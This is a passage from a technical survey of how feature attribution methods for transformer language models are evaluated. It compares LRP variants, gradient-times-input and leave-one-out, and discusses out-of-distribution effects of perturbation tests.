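| BERT-base | 0.080 | 0.292 | 0.775 | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| BERT-large | 0.080 | 0.212 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.641 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.592 | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.277 | 0.321 | 0.579 | 0.823 | 0.779 |
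| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.241 | 0.365 | 0.283 | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.241 | 0.377 | 0.275 | 0.747 | 0.885 |

Both forms of LRP beat gradient-times-input by a wide margin on all six models. On GPT-2 small, gradient-times-input did slightly worse than random scores. The gradient norm, which leaves out the embedding, did far better than gradient-times-input on BERT and GPT-2, possibly because positive and negative products cancel when gradient-times-input sums them. On Llama, the norm had no such advantage.

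CP-LRP scored higher than AttnLRP on both GPT-2 models and lower on the other four. The best method on GPT-2 was ALTI-Logit, which scored 0.867 on the small model and 0.885 on the XL model. It traces contributions to the logit through the attention layers but not through the feed-forward layers. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking depends on the model family, since the architectures share most of their components. Gated layers might account for part of AttnLRP's lead on Llama, but not for the opposite results on BERT and GPT-2, which have no gated layers.

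Grammar defines what should determine the verb, but a model may use other clues. In "The keys, which were on the table, are lost", the word "were" also shows that the subject is plural. An attribution that gave "were" a high score could be faithful to the model and still do worse on the test.

A benchmark's labels can also be wrong. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the highest-placed subject token) of about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the correct subjects.

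Changing the measure can reverse the main result. Arras and colleagues also checked whether the subject's tokens had positive scores while all other tokens had zero or negative ones. Gradient-times-input came first on all six models by this measure, with scores of 0.50 to 0.61, and both forms of LRP did worse than the random baseline of 0.50. They concluded that the measure rests on a false assumption, because words other than the subject can also support the right verb form. That is reasonable, but the reversal shows how strongly the ranking of the methods depends on deciding in advance what a good attribution looks like.

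### Agreement with leave-one-out

An attribution that reproduced the LOO scores in one backward pass would save a lot of computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared how closely CP-LRP and AttnLRP match those scores on two versions of BERT-base, one fine-tuned on the SST sentences and one on IMDB. The researchers blocked attention to each token in turn and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. For each text, they computed the Pearson correlation between these changes and the attribution scores, then averaged the correlations over the texts.

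They also ran the cumulative test and reported the LeRF score minus the MoRF score. Their other baselines were integrated gradients and attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of successive layers. They did not test gradient-times-input.

| Attribution | SST: correlation with LOO | SST: LeRF − MoRF | IMDB: correlation with LOO | IMDB: LeRF − MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
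| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with LOO much more closely than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP had the slightly higher score in the cumulative test. Within that test, AttnLRP was better at finding the most important words (a MoRF score of 0.05 against 0.22, where lower is better), while CP-LRP was better at finding the unimportant ones (a LeRF score of 1.00 against 0.88, where higher is better).

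On IMDB, CP-LRP led on both measures, but its lead in correlation was only 0.01. You et al. suggest that words in longer texts are more strongly related, which would make all single-word scores less informative. Their IMDB curves also come from a coarser test than their SST curves, because they removed 16 neighbouring tokens at a time to save computation.

You et al. report no margins of error, which matters most for the cumulative scores on SST, where the methods differ by only 0.04. The difference in correlation on SST, 0.52 against 0.22, is harder to dismiss.

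### Why LOO can lose the cumulative test

LOO scored lower than both forms of LRP in the cumulative test on both datasets, and on IMDB its score was less than half of either's. This can happen because LOO measures the effect of removing a word while all the others are present, but after the first removal in a cumulative test, some words are already missing.

Suppose a review calls a film "dull", "boring" and "dim". The logit difference in favor of "negative" gets 2 points if the review contains "dull", "boring" or both, and 0.5 points if it contains "dim", so the full review scores 2.5. Removing only "dull" or only "boring" changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out (LOO) score of 0, while "dim" has 0.5. An attribution that splits the 2 points evenly would give "dull" and "boring" 1 each and "dim" 0.5.

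| Words removed | LOO, MoRF | LOO, LeRF | Split credit, MoRF | Split credit, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.625 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.625 |

On the cumulative test (LeRF − MoRF), the split-credit attribution scores 0.25 and LOO scores −0.25. But the split-credit scores (1, 1, 0.5) have a correlation of −1 with the LOO scores (0, 0, 0.5), the lowest possible. An attribution can therefore score higher on the cumulative test because it differs from LOO.

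If both tests use the same removal operation, no order can beat LOO at the first step, because LOO tests the removal of each word individually and finds the one with the largest effect. LOO loses at later steps. This fits the results on SST, where the sentences are short and contain little repetition. LOO had the best LeRF score, 1.11, but its MoRF score of 0.33 was worse than that of either form of LRP. LOO fell much further behind on IMDB, where the long reviews have many more words that can substitute for one another.

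The two measures also differ in that the Pearson correlation depends on the sizes of the scores, while the cumulative test uses only their order. One token with a very large score can therefore dominate the correlation. A method that estimates the largest effect well could do well on the correlation even if it orders the remaining tokens poorly.

Neither result establishes which attribution is right in general. By definition, LOO measures how the output would change if the reviewer had left out the word "dull", apart from any side effects of the removal, and CP-LRP approximated LOO better on SST. A cumulative test is more informative about which words together produced the label, because LOO can miss all of them.

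### How the softmax rule can hurt agreement

You et al. blame much of AttnLRP's low correlation on the way it passes relevance through the softmax. When all the attention logits are equal, the softmax still gives every token some attention, so they expect LRP to spread relevance over tokens that have no real effect. They also argue that when the logits are large but similar, the derivative at the current point poorly predicts the effect of removing a token.

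The first reason applies less well to AttnLRP than to earlier variants, because AttnLRP gives no relevance to a logit of zero. The second is more convincing, and a single attention layer shows why. If a token has weight $A_j$ and value $v_j$, and the layer's output is $y$, blocking attention to that token lowers the output by

$$\frac{A_j\,(v_j - y)}{1 - A_j}$$

The AttnLRP rules give the token's logit $s_j$ a relevance of

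$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, s_j\, A_j\,(v_j - y)$$

The two expressions have the same sign only if $s_j$ is positive, because the rule estimates the effect of moving the logit to zero, whereas blocking attention moves it to minus infinity. Moving a negative logit to zero gives the token more attention.

In the earlier two-token example, blocking the first token would raise the output by 2.4, so the relevance of −0.33 given to that token's logit at least has the right sign. Lowering both logits equally until the first is −1 leaves the output unchanged but changes that relevance to +0.24, which has the wrong sign. CP-LRP avoids this error by ignoring the logits, but its score for the first token's value also has the wrong sign.

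The comparison on BERT can't show that this error caused the low correlation. CP-LRP skips the softmax, but it also gives the values all the relevance instead of half, and You et al. acknowledge that both differences contribute to the gap between the two methods.

### Changing the rule layer by layer

You et al. also started from AttnLRP and switched the attention rule to CP-LRP's in some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, switching only the last layer left the correlation with LOO at 0.22. Switching the last three raised it to 0.38, the last five to 0.53, and the last six to 0.55. Switching all 12 gave 0.52, while switching only the first six gave 0.29. This pattern supports their conclusion that the softmax rule reduces agreement most in the middle and later layers, several of which have flatter attention distributions.

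The cumulative scores on SST follow no such pattern. Switching layer 7 alone lowered the LeRF − MoRF score from 0.83 to 0.74, and switching layer 10 alone raised it to 0.93. Switching layers 2 to 12 gave the highest score, 0.98, but adding layer 1 lowered it to 0.79. Switching one layer can thus change the score by more than the difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP, so AttnLRP's narrow win on SST is weak evidence that it is the better method.

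On IMDB, the two measures responded to different layers:

| Layers switched to CP-LRP's rule | Correlation with LOO | LeRF − MoRF |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Switching the first nine layers improved the correlation and hardly changed the cumulative score, while switching the last two improved the cumulative score but lowered the correlation. CP-LRP and AttnLRP therefore have nearly equal correlations on IMDB because the two changes in correlation offset each other. These results also complicate the conclusion about later layers, because on IMDB the last two layers agreed better with LOO under AttnLRP's rule.

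### The order of multiplication in linear attention

The half-rule can give different scores to two programs that compute the same function, as the product of three factors showed. To test whether this also happens in a trained network, You and colleagues built a small attention model without a softmax, in which the output $QK^\top V$ can be computed as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$. Both versions had the same weights and recognized about 85% of handwritten digits in 14-by-14-pixel images.

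LOO and integrated gradients each gave identical scores for the two versions. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, although the predictions were the same.

However, the order does not explain why AttnLRP disagrees with LOO, because their correlation was close to zero in both versions (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients, which the order does not affect, had a correlation of −0.37 with LOO. You et al. conclude that giving the same scores to equivalent networks is necessary for a good attribution but not sufficient.

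In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications and prevents this regrouping. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it is in BERT or Llama.

You et al. acknowledge that they tested only BERT and this small network, and that they did not compare all the possible LRP rules or the wider range of gradient-based methods. They also note that blocking tokens may give the model inputs unlike its training data, which would distort the LOO scores they use as their standard. They propose no improved rule.

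### Results on Llama 3.1 and the choice of baselines

More recent results confirm the weakness of gradient-times-input but provide little evidence about LRP. Jantsch and colleagues introduced Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) in March 2026 and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B by replacing embeddings with zeros. Their total score is the probability that remains when only the top tokens are kept minus the probability that remains when they are removed, averaged over different numbers of tokens.

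| Attribution | Factual prompts | SQuAD v2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient-times-input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

As in the tests by Achtibat and colleagues, gradient-times-input scored close to random on film reviews and well above random on SQuAD. It may work better when the answer appears in one place than when the evidence is spread over a whole review. But it also scored close to random on the short factual prompts, and its SQuAD score was less than half that of the average attention weights from the last token.

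The input baselines include no form of LRP. This is a serious omission because the results can't show whether LTP improves on AttnLRP, the method it most resembles. LTP borrows AttnLRP's expansion of the softmax. Like AttnLRP, it also holds the normalization divisor constant and divides credit in gated layers between the gate and the other factor. AttnLRP divides this credit equally, while LTP uses adjustable weights.

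Researchers usually test their own methods, so the choice of baselines matters. Ali et al., Achtibat et al. and Jantsch et al. each introduced a method and found that it did best overall. The two groups that did not propose a new method got more mixed results. You et al. found that the ranking depends on the test, and Arras et al. found that it depends on the model, even though two of the latter group had also worked on AttnLRP.

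The largest model in the comparisons of gradient-times-input, CP-LRP and AttnLRP is Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters. Achtibat and colleagues tested it only on whether the top token lay in the answer, and they stored its weights at 4-bit precision to save memory. The largest model they used in a removal test was Llama 2 7B. Jantsch and colleagues include Qwen2.5 32B among their models, but they did not use LRP as an input baseline, so their results don't show how CP-LRP and AttnLRP would compare at that size.

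## When removing words produces inputs the model was not trained on

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and the probability falls to 0.40 when a researcher masks "dull". The drop may come from losing a word the model relied on, or from the masked text being unlike the reviews the model was trained on. Those reviews don't contain strings of hash signs or sentences with half their words cut out, so training did little to determine how the model responds to such texts, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. A perturbation test measures only the total drop of 0.50, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

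Suppose removing a word from a review lowers a model's probability from 0.90 to 0.40. To separate the effect of losing the word's evidence from the effect of an unfamiliar input, a researcher would need a second model that gives the same outputs on ordinary reviews but has also learned to handle missing words. If the second model's probability fell only to 0.60, lost evidence would account for 0.30 of the first model's drop and the unfamiliar input for 0.20. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object that this comparison no longer addresses the model under study. They argue that the word's effect on that model is unambiguous, because removing it changed the output.

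They still think such tests mislead, for another reason. People take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs the data never covered, the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting weights. Their example is a BERT model that learned to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking "dull" leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in training. If the output for "dull" is 0.9 and two training runs happen to give the mask token 0.2 and 0.8, the word's importance score is 0.7 in one run and 0.1 in the other, even though both models learned the same thing about it.

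A drop of 0.50 always supports the claim that masking the word changes the output, but it supports the claim that the model uses the word as evidence only if the mask itself contributes little to the drop.

### How the replacement changes the result

Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from texts in five ways and compared the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa. Because the words were the same, any difference in accuracy came from the removal method. Blocking attention and inserting a mask token lowered accuracy the least. With BERT on SST-2, zeroing the embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than inserting the mask token did. With RoBERTa, deleting the words lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

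Their fifth option averaged the prediction over words that a language model proposed for the gaps. Its accuracy was often more than 10 points below that of the best option, even though it produces the most natural text. When most of a review is missing, the language model may fill the gaps with text that expresses a different opinion. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how much the inputs differ from the training data.

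*Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out that when a test replaces words with a padding token or a random token, attributions score better if they pick words far in meaning from the replacement.

These problems are larger for general-purpose chat models. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replaced 10% to 50% of the words in SST-2 sentences, using different attribution methods to choose the words. They flagged an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table shows the percentage flagged for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the effects of many random removals.

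| Replacement | Words chosen by gradient norm | Words chosen by leave-one-out | Words chosen by KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Blocked attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Words written by GPT-J | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Words written by Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The options that worked best for BERT and RoBERTa do badly here. The first row also shows that using the same replacement for every attribution method doesn't make the comparison fair. Deleting the words selected by KernelSHAP left a strange sentence four times as often as deleting those selected by the gradient norm, so part of any difference between their scores could come from how strange the sentences are.

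For a Gemma 2B fine-tuned on SST-2, no more than 2.3% of inputs were flagged with any replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models tolerate damaged text better. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect odd text, so the low figures may partly reflect weaker detection. However, the rankings of attribution methods also support their conclusion. All the replacements produced similar rankings on the fine-tuned model, while only those written by language models did so on the instruction-tuned model.

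### Information in the pattern of gaps

The positions of the removed words or pixels can reveal what was there. For example, if an attribution outlines a bird, removing the pixels it highlights leaves a hole in the shape of a bird. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrated this by training an image classifier on the masks alone, which show where pixels are missing but contain none of the picture. The masks held almost as much information about the class as the masked images did.

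The same can happen with text if a model trains on the altered inputs. Suppose an attribution method usually picks words from the last sentence of negative reviews and the first sentence of positive ones. A model trained on the masked reviews could learn that a gap near the end means "negative". Its accuracy would stay high, and we would wrongly conclude that the removed words didn't matter. Filling every gap with the same token makes this pattern easy for the model to detect.

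A model that never trained on text with gaps hasn't learned such a code, but the position of the gaps still affects how disrupted the text is. Removing five neighbouring words may take out a whole clause and leave a grammatical sentence, while removing five scattered words leaves fragments. Random removal usually scatters its gaps, so it may do more damage than removing a phrase chosen by an attribution method, for reasons unrelated to the evidence the removed words carry.

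*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the leak by training and testing with masks chosen independently of the image's content and label. It deletes only one patch at a time, so a version for text could miss words that repeat the same evidence, as leave-one-out (LOO) can.

### Markers, positions and chat templates

Decoder-only models, such as Llama and Gemma, predict each token from the ones before it. Their ordinary training does not involve filling in missing tokens. They also depend on tokens that are unrelated to the review.

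The marker for the beginning of the text is the clearest case. Every later position can attend to it, and a head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. Suppose a head gives the marker 0.9 of its weight, the marker's value is close to zero, and ten words share the remaining 0.1 equally. Blocking attention to the marker raises each word's weight from 0.01 to 0.1, so the head's output becomes about ten times as large. The label could change even though the marker contains no information about the film. Deleting the marker may have a different effect, because the first word moves into the first position and may take over the marker's role.

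Deletion shifts the positions of later tokens, so *COFT* (2026), a method for fairer reasoning in language models, replaces a span of $k$ tokens with $k$ placeholders to keep the original and altered prompts aligned. But the placeholders may themselves be unfamiliar to the model. For Gemma, a mask token kept the positions but made over 90% of the sentences strange.

Chat models are also trained on inputs that follow a template. If a perturbation breaks the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may write a new marker or continue the user's message instead of giving a label. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) ended Llama's input with the tokens that open the assistant's turn, because the model might not answer in the expected format without them, but Mistral didn't need them.

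Such a failure can look like lost evidence. Suppose a perturbation lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.88 to 0.22 and that of "positive" from 0.12 to 0.03, with the remaining 0.75 on tokens that aren't labels. "Negative" still has 88% of the probability that the two labels share, so the model's preference between them hasn't changed. Recording the logit difference between the labels avoids this mistake.

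### Keeping the amount of text constant

In their January 2026 paper, Huang and Chan mainly examine a fault in soft perturbation, which zeroes embeddings at random with probabilities that depend on their attribution scores. Because the scores determine how much of the text remains, an attribution with higher average scores keeps more of it in the sufficiency test and can look better without identifying the important words any better.

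Their solution is to fix the expected share of words kept, $\pi$. They raise each of the $m$ scores $s_i$, which lie between 0 and 1, to a power $\alpha$ chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01 keep about one word out of four on average. Their square roots, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, keep 1.6 words, although the ranking is the same. With $\pi = 0.4$, $\alpha$ is 0.5 for the first set and 1 for the second, which makes the two sets identical, so they get the same result. In the comprehensiveness test, $\pi$ is the expected share of words removed rather than kept.

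For each input, Huang and Chan varied $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and averaged 15 random perturbations at each step. They measured how much the whole next-token distribution changed, relative to its change when all the embeddings are set to zero, and summarized the results as an area under the curve. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on yes/no questions about a passage, questions about stories, biographies, and two sets of film reviews.

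The next table compares the old and new sufficiency scores for Llama on IMDb. The two scores use different scales, so only the rankings are comparable. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input, and value zeroing measures the effect of zeroing one token's representation at a time.

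| Attribution | Expected words kept, original test | Original sufficiency | Sufficiency with equal shares kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient-times-input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
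| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores fell from second place to last, while attention and value zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two. The original scores mostly followed the number of words kept. Value zeroing and attention also took the top two places in an ordinary deletion test on the same reviews, which supports the new ranking.

Across all five datasets, gradient-times-input did better than random scores on sufficiency, averaging 0.504 against 0.427 on Llama and 0.467 against 0.365 on Mistral. On comprehensiveness, it did better on Llama (0.878 against 0.779) but slightly worse on Mistral (0.493 against 0.499) and Llama 3.1 70B (0.372 against 0.377). For Mistral on SST-2, random scores had the highest comprehensiveness of all nine methods.

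Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both 7B and 8B models, but its lead on Llama depends on the yes/no question dataset, where it scored 2.398. None of its other scores reached 0.8, and without that dataset its average drops to fourth, behind value zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. A score above 1 means that removing part of the input changed the output more than zeroing all of it. Lost evidence can hardly explain that, which suggests that the score is affected by how unlike the training data the altered inputs are, although a few inputs with tiny denominators could also inflate the average.

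Huang and Chan report that the methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ is above about 0.5. They don't know whether the task needs more context or the methods rank the top words wrongly. A third possibility is that when most embeddings are zero, the input is so unusual that it hardly matters which words are kept.

Huang and Chan also ran the tests with the attention weights fixed at their original values, so that the remaining words couldn't absorb the missing words' attention. Gradient-times-input then beat random scores on both measures and both models, though only by 0.611 to 0.602 for comprehensiveness on Mistral. CP-LRP also treats attention weights as constants and would suit this version well, but they didn't test any form of LRP.

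The method controls the amount of text but not how natural it is. Zhao and Aletras randomly kept or zeroed each entry of a token's embedding separately, whereas Huang and Chan make one random draw for the whole embedding. The model therefore still receives some tokens as all zeros, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that these inputs may differ from natural text.

### What the remedies cost

Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 removing the top-ranked words from all the training and test texts, training a new model on what is left, and measuring its accuracy. The new model is then tested on the kind of text it was trained on, but it is not the model that the attributions were meant to explain. Suppose the original model relied on "dull" and ignored "boring". If an attribution method correctly ranks "dull" at the top and the word is removed everywhere, the new model can learn to use "boring"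 and may be just as accurate. The method would then score poorly despite being correct. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, can evaluate only large sets of explanations at once, and may let the new model infer labels from the pattern of removed words.

Another approach is to train the model on texts with missing words from the start and then use that same model. For each training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label and between 50% and 95% of its words missing. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. The differences between ways of replacing the missing words almost disappeared.

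The training also changed the faithfulness scores. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of the best word set found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Much of the original score may therefore have come from the inputs being unfamiliar to the model. But the training also teaches the model to keep its label even when the evidence is removed, which would lower comprehensiveness too. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the training reversed the ranking of two methods. Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME before the training (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better) and worse after it (31.0 against 27.1).

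*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies the same idea by fine-tuning RoBERTa on masked texts. The fine-tuning didn't reduce performance on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked texts had become in-distribution. Mask training is the most convincing remedy for someone who controls the model and will deploy the fine-tuned version. It doesn't help explain a model already in use, because fine-tuning changes the model.

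Using a language model to write replacement words does not require changing the model under study. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained editor models to rewrite the top-ranked words so that the label would change, and counted how many words they had to mask. On IMDb with the instruction-tuned Gemma, gradient-times-input needed 41% to 42% of the words, depending on the editor, and random selection needed 45% to 46%. On news topics, no method consistently beat random selection. This approach requires a capable editor and is slow on long texts, and the editor may exploit a shortcut in the model under study.

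It also measures something slightly different, because it finds the places where a rewrite most easily reverses the label, and those may not be the words that produced it. For example, an editor can add praise by replacing "dull" with "superb", but also by replacing the neutral word "story" with "masterpiece".

Soft perturbation needs no training. Zhao and Aletras found that it distinguished real attributions from random scores better than the ordinary tests did in 16 of 18 comparisons, but its success rates stayed close to one half. A partly zeroed embedding isn't a word either, so this improvement doesn't show that the inputs became more natural. Soft perturbation can also change which method looks best. Of five attribution methods, DeepLIFT did best against random scores under soft comprehensiveness and second worst under the ordinary version. Differences in the amount of text kept, like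 those that Huang and Chan found, may have affected these comparisons.

The option that takes the least compute is to correct the model's output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) applies a linear correction to the logits to reduce the systematic bias that missing features cause. This correction requires access to the logits, leaves other biases in place, and may work less well for some kinds of model.

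### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, sets two conditions for faithfulness. Agreement requires that the scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions, and validity requires that the model's training covered those interventions. By this standard, masking tests on ordinary models lack validity. Gradients lack agreement because they measure the effects of tiny changes, while people want to know about whole words.

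Guide Labs built Steerling-8B to meet the standard by training it to restore texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. The model has therefore been trained on inputs in which masks mark missing information. This required a new pretraining run on 1.2 trillion tokens. Guide Labs reports average benchmark results within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

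Even if a model handles masked inputs well, attribution scores may not predict the effects of masking. Guide Labs defines a token's score as the change in the logit when that token alone is masked, which is a LOO score. These scores match the effects of single masks by definition, but they can be badly wrong when several tokens are masked together. In the earlier review, "dull" and "boring" carry the same 2 points of evidence, so masking either word alone changes nothing and both score 0. Adding the scores predicts that masking both will have no effect, but it lowers the output by 2.

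Even a model trained with masks may treat a mask as a hidden word rather than as no word at all. If it was trained to fill in masked words, it may predict from "a painfully ___ story" that the hidden word is negative. The test then measures the effect of hiding the word, which can be much smaller than the effect of the reviewer never having written it.

The definition of validity is least helpful for the ordinary models that most researchers have to explain. Llama's training included no masks but many sentences without an adjective. Deleting "dull" from "A dull story, handsomely shot" leaves ordinary English, and the definition doesn't settle whether training covered that change. It also treats validity as yes-or-no, while the share of strange sentences for the instruction-tuned Gemma ranged from under 2% to over 99%, depending on the replacement. Guide Labs says its approach also applies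 to fine-tuning, with weaker guarantees. For a model that nobody can retrain, it makes more sense to treat validity as a matter of degree and measure it, and researchers can check agreement on any model.

### Checks to run on an ordinary model

The most useful check is to repeat the test with two replacements and compare each result with random removal under the same replacement. Suppose the average drops in probability for two attributions, A and B, are as follows:

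| Replacement | Random | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Mask token | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Masking words produces larger drops than deleting them, but masking random words already produces most of the drop. Both attributions beat random removal under both deletion and masking, which is fairly good evidence that they find relevant words. This evidence doesn't show which attribution is better, because A leads under deletion and B under masking.

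The random removals should match the attribution-guided removals in number and, if possible, in pattern. If the attribution-guided test removes two three-word phrases, the random baseline should too. The researcher can then compute the likelihood the model assigns to each altered text and report the share of texts whose likelihood falls outside the range of the originals, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did. If this share differs greatly between two attributions, comparing them only on texts with similar likelihoods reduces the problem.

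It also helps to run the model on a text in which every word is masked and to report results separately for each predicted label. Suppose the model gives the masked text a 0.30 probability of being negative and 0.70 of being positive. Masking every word then lowers the predicted label's probability by 0.60 for a negative review that starts at 0.90, but by only 0.20 for a positive review that starts at the same probability. A mostly negative test set would therefore make every attribution method look more faithful.

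For chat models, the researcher should remove words only from the review and record both the total probability of the two labels and the difference between their logits. If the total drops sharply, the model has stopped answering the question, and the researcher should report that text separately.

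## Redundant words, tuned methods and scores that cannot be compared

A perturbation test can mislead even if every altered text resembles the text the model was trained on. When words repeat each other's evidence or depend on each other, the effect of removing one word depends on which others remain.

Suppose a model's output for "negative" is max(a, b), the larger of two numbers. The word "dull" sets a = 1.0 and "boring" sets b = 0.9, and removing a word sets its number to zero. The output falls to 0.9 without "dull" and stays at 1.0 without "boring", so their leave-one-out (LOO) scores are 0.1 and 0. Removing both words lowers the output by 1.0.

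Another model multiplies the two numbers, and both equal 1, so removing either word removes the whole output.

| Scores | max: a | max: b | max: sum | a·b: a | a·b: b | a·b: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal splitting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the maximum of two numbers, gradient-times-input assigns the whole score to the larger one, because a small change in the smaller one doesn't change the output. LRP does the same if the network computes the maximum from linear layers and a ReLU. If "boring" rose from 0.9 to 1.01, the scores would switch from 1.0 and 0 to 0 and 1.01, although the output would rise by only 0.01. The half-rule covers only products, so splitting the maximum equally is just a convention. For inputs of 1.0 and 0.9, the Shapley values are close to an equal split,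 at 0.55 and 0.45.

Each row is correct for a different question. Gradient-times-input identifies the word whose number reached the output, LOO measures how much the output would change if one word were removed, and equal splitting treats the two words as interchangeable, which they nearly are. No single set of scores can do all three. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about sensitivity-n, a test of whether the scores of a group of words add up to the effect of removing the group. If either of two words is enough for an output of 1, the test requires each word to score 0 and the two scores to add up to 1, which is impossible.

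The same problem affects rankings once there is a third word. Suppose "dim" adds 0.3 to the maximum, so the full output is 1.3. Removing "dim" lowers the output by 0.3, more than removing any other single word. The most damaging pair to remove is "dull" and "boring", which lowers it by 1.0, while removing "dim" and "dull" lowers it by only 0.4. A ranking that is best for one removal therefore can't be best for two. Two researchers, one measuring comprehensiveness with one word and the other with two, could reach opposite conclusions about the same two attributions, even though every step of this model is known.

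The test can't distinguish between attributions for the product. Both orders lower the output to zero at the first step, so a random ranking gets the same AOPC as any other.

### Searching for the best order

The AOPC of an order depends only on the model's outputs for the shortened texts, so a program can match or beat every attribution by trying removals and keeping the order that scores highest. For the three-word model it would return "dull", "boring", "dim". It would return the same order for a model that added 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3, so you can't tell from the order whether the words' effects overlap or add up.

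Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, repeat an objection that Ju and colleagues raised against this whole family of tests. Each test uses its own way of scoring words as the ground truth, so it mostly measures how closely an explanation resembles the test.

The objection is strongest against methods that already use the results of removals. A search tries the same removals that the test scores, KernelSHAP uses the model's outputs for many random removals, and LOO uses its outputs for single-word removals. Gradient-times-input and LRP use only one forward and one backward pass on the intact text. If they predict which removals will hurt the model's output without trying any, that is evidence about the model in a way that a search result isn't. The order found by a search is better used as a ceiling for the other scores than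 as a competitor.

The order a search finds can also depend on accidents of one replacement method, such as a word whose mask happens to confuse the model. Finding the order by deleting words and then scoring it by masking them would expose some of these accidents. Brandl and Eberle's greedy ordering of the words in self-explanations is a search of this kind and needs the same caution.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

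Scores can also rise because someone changes the model. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper that raises comprehensiveness and sufficiency while barely changing the model's behaviour on ordinary texts. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being good once people optimize for it.

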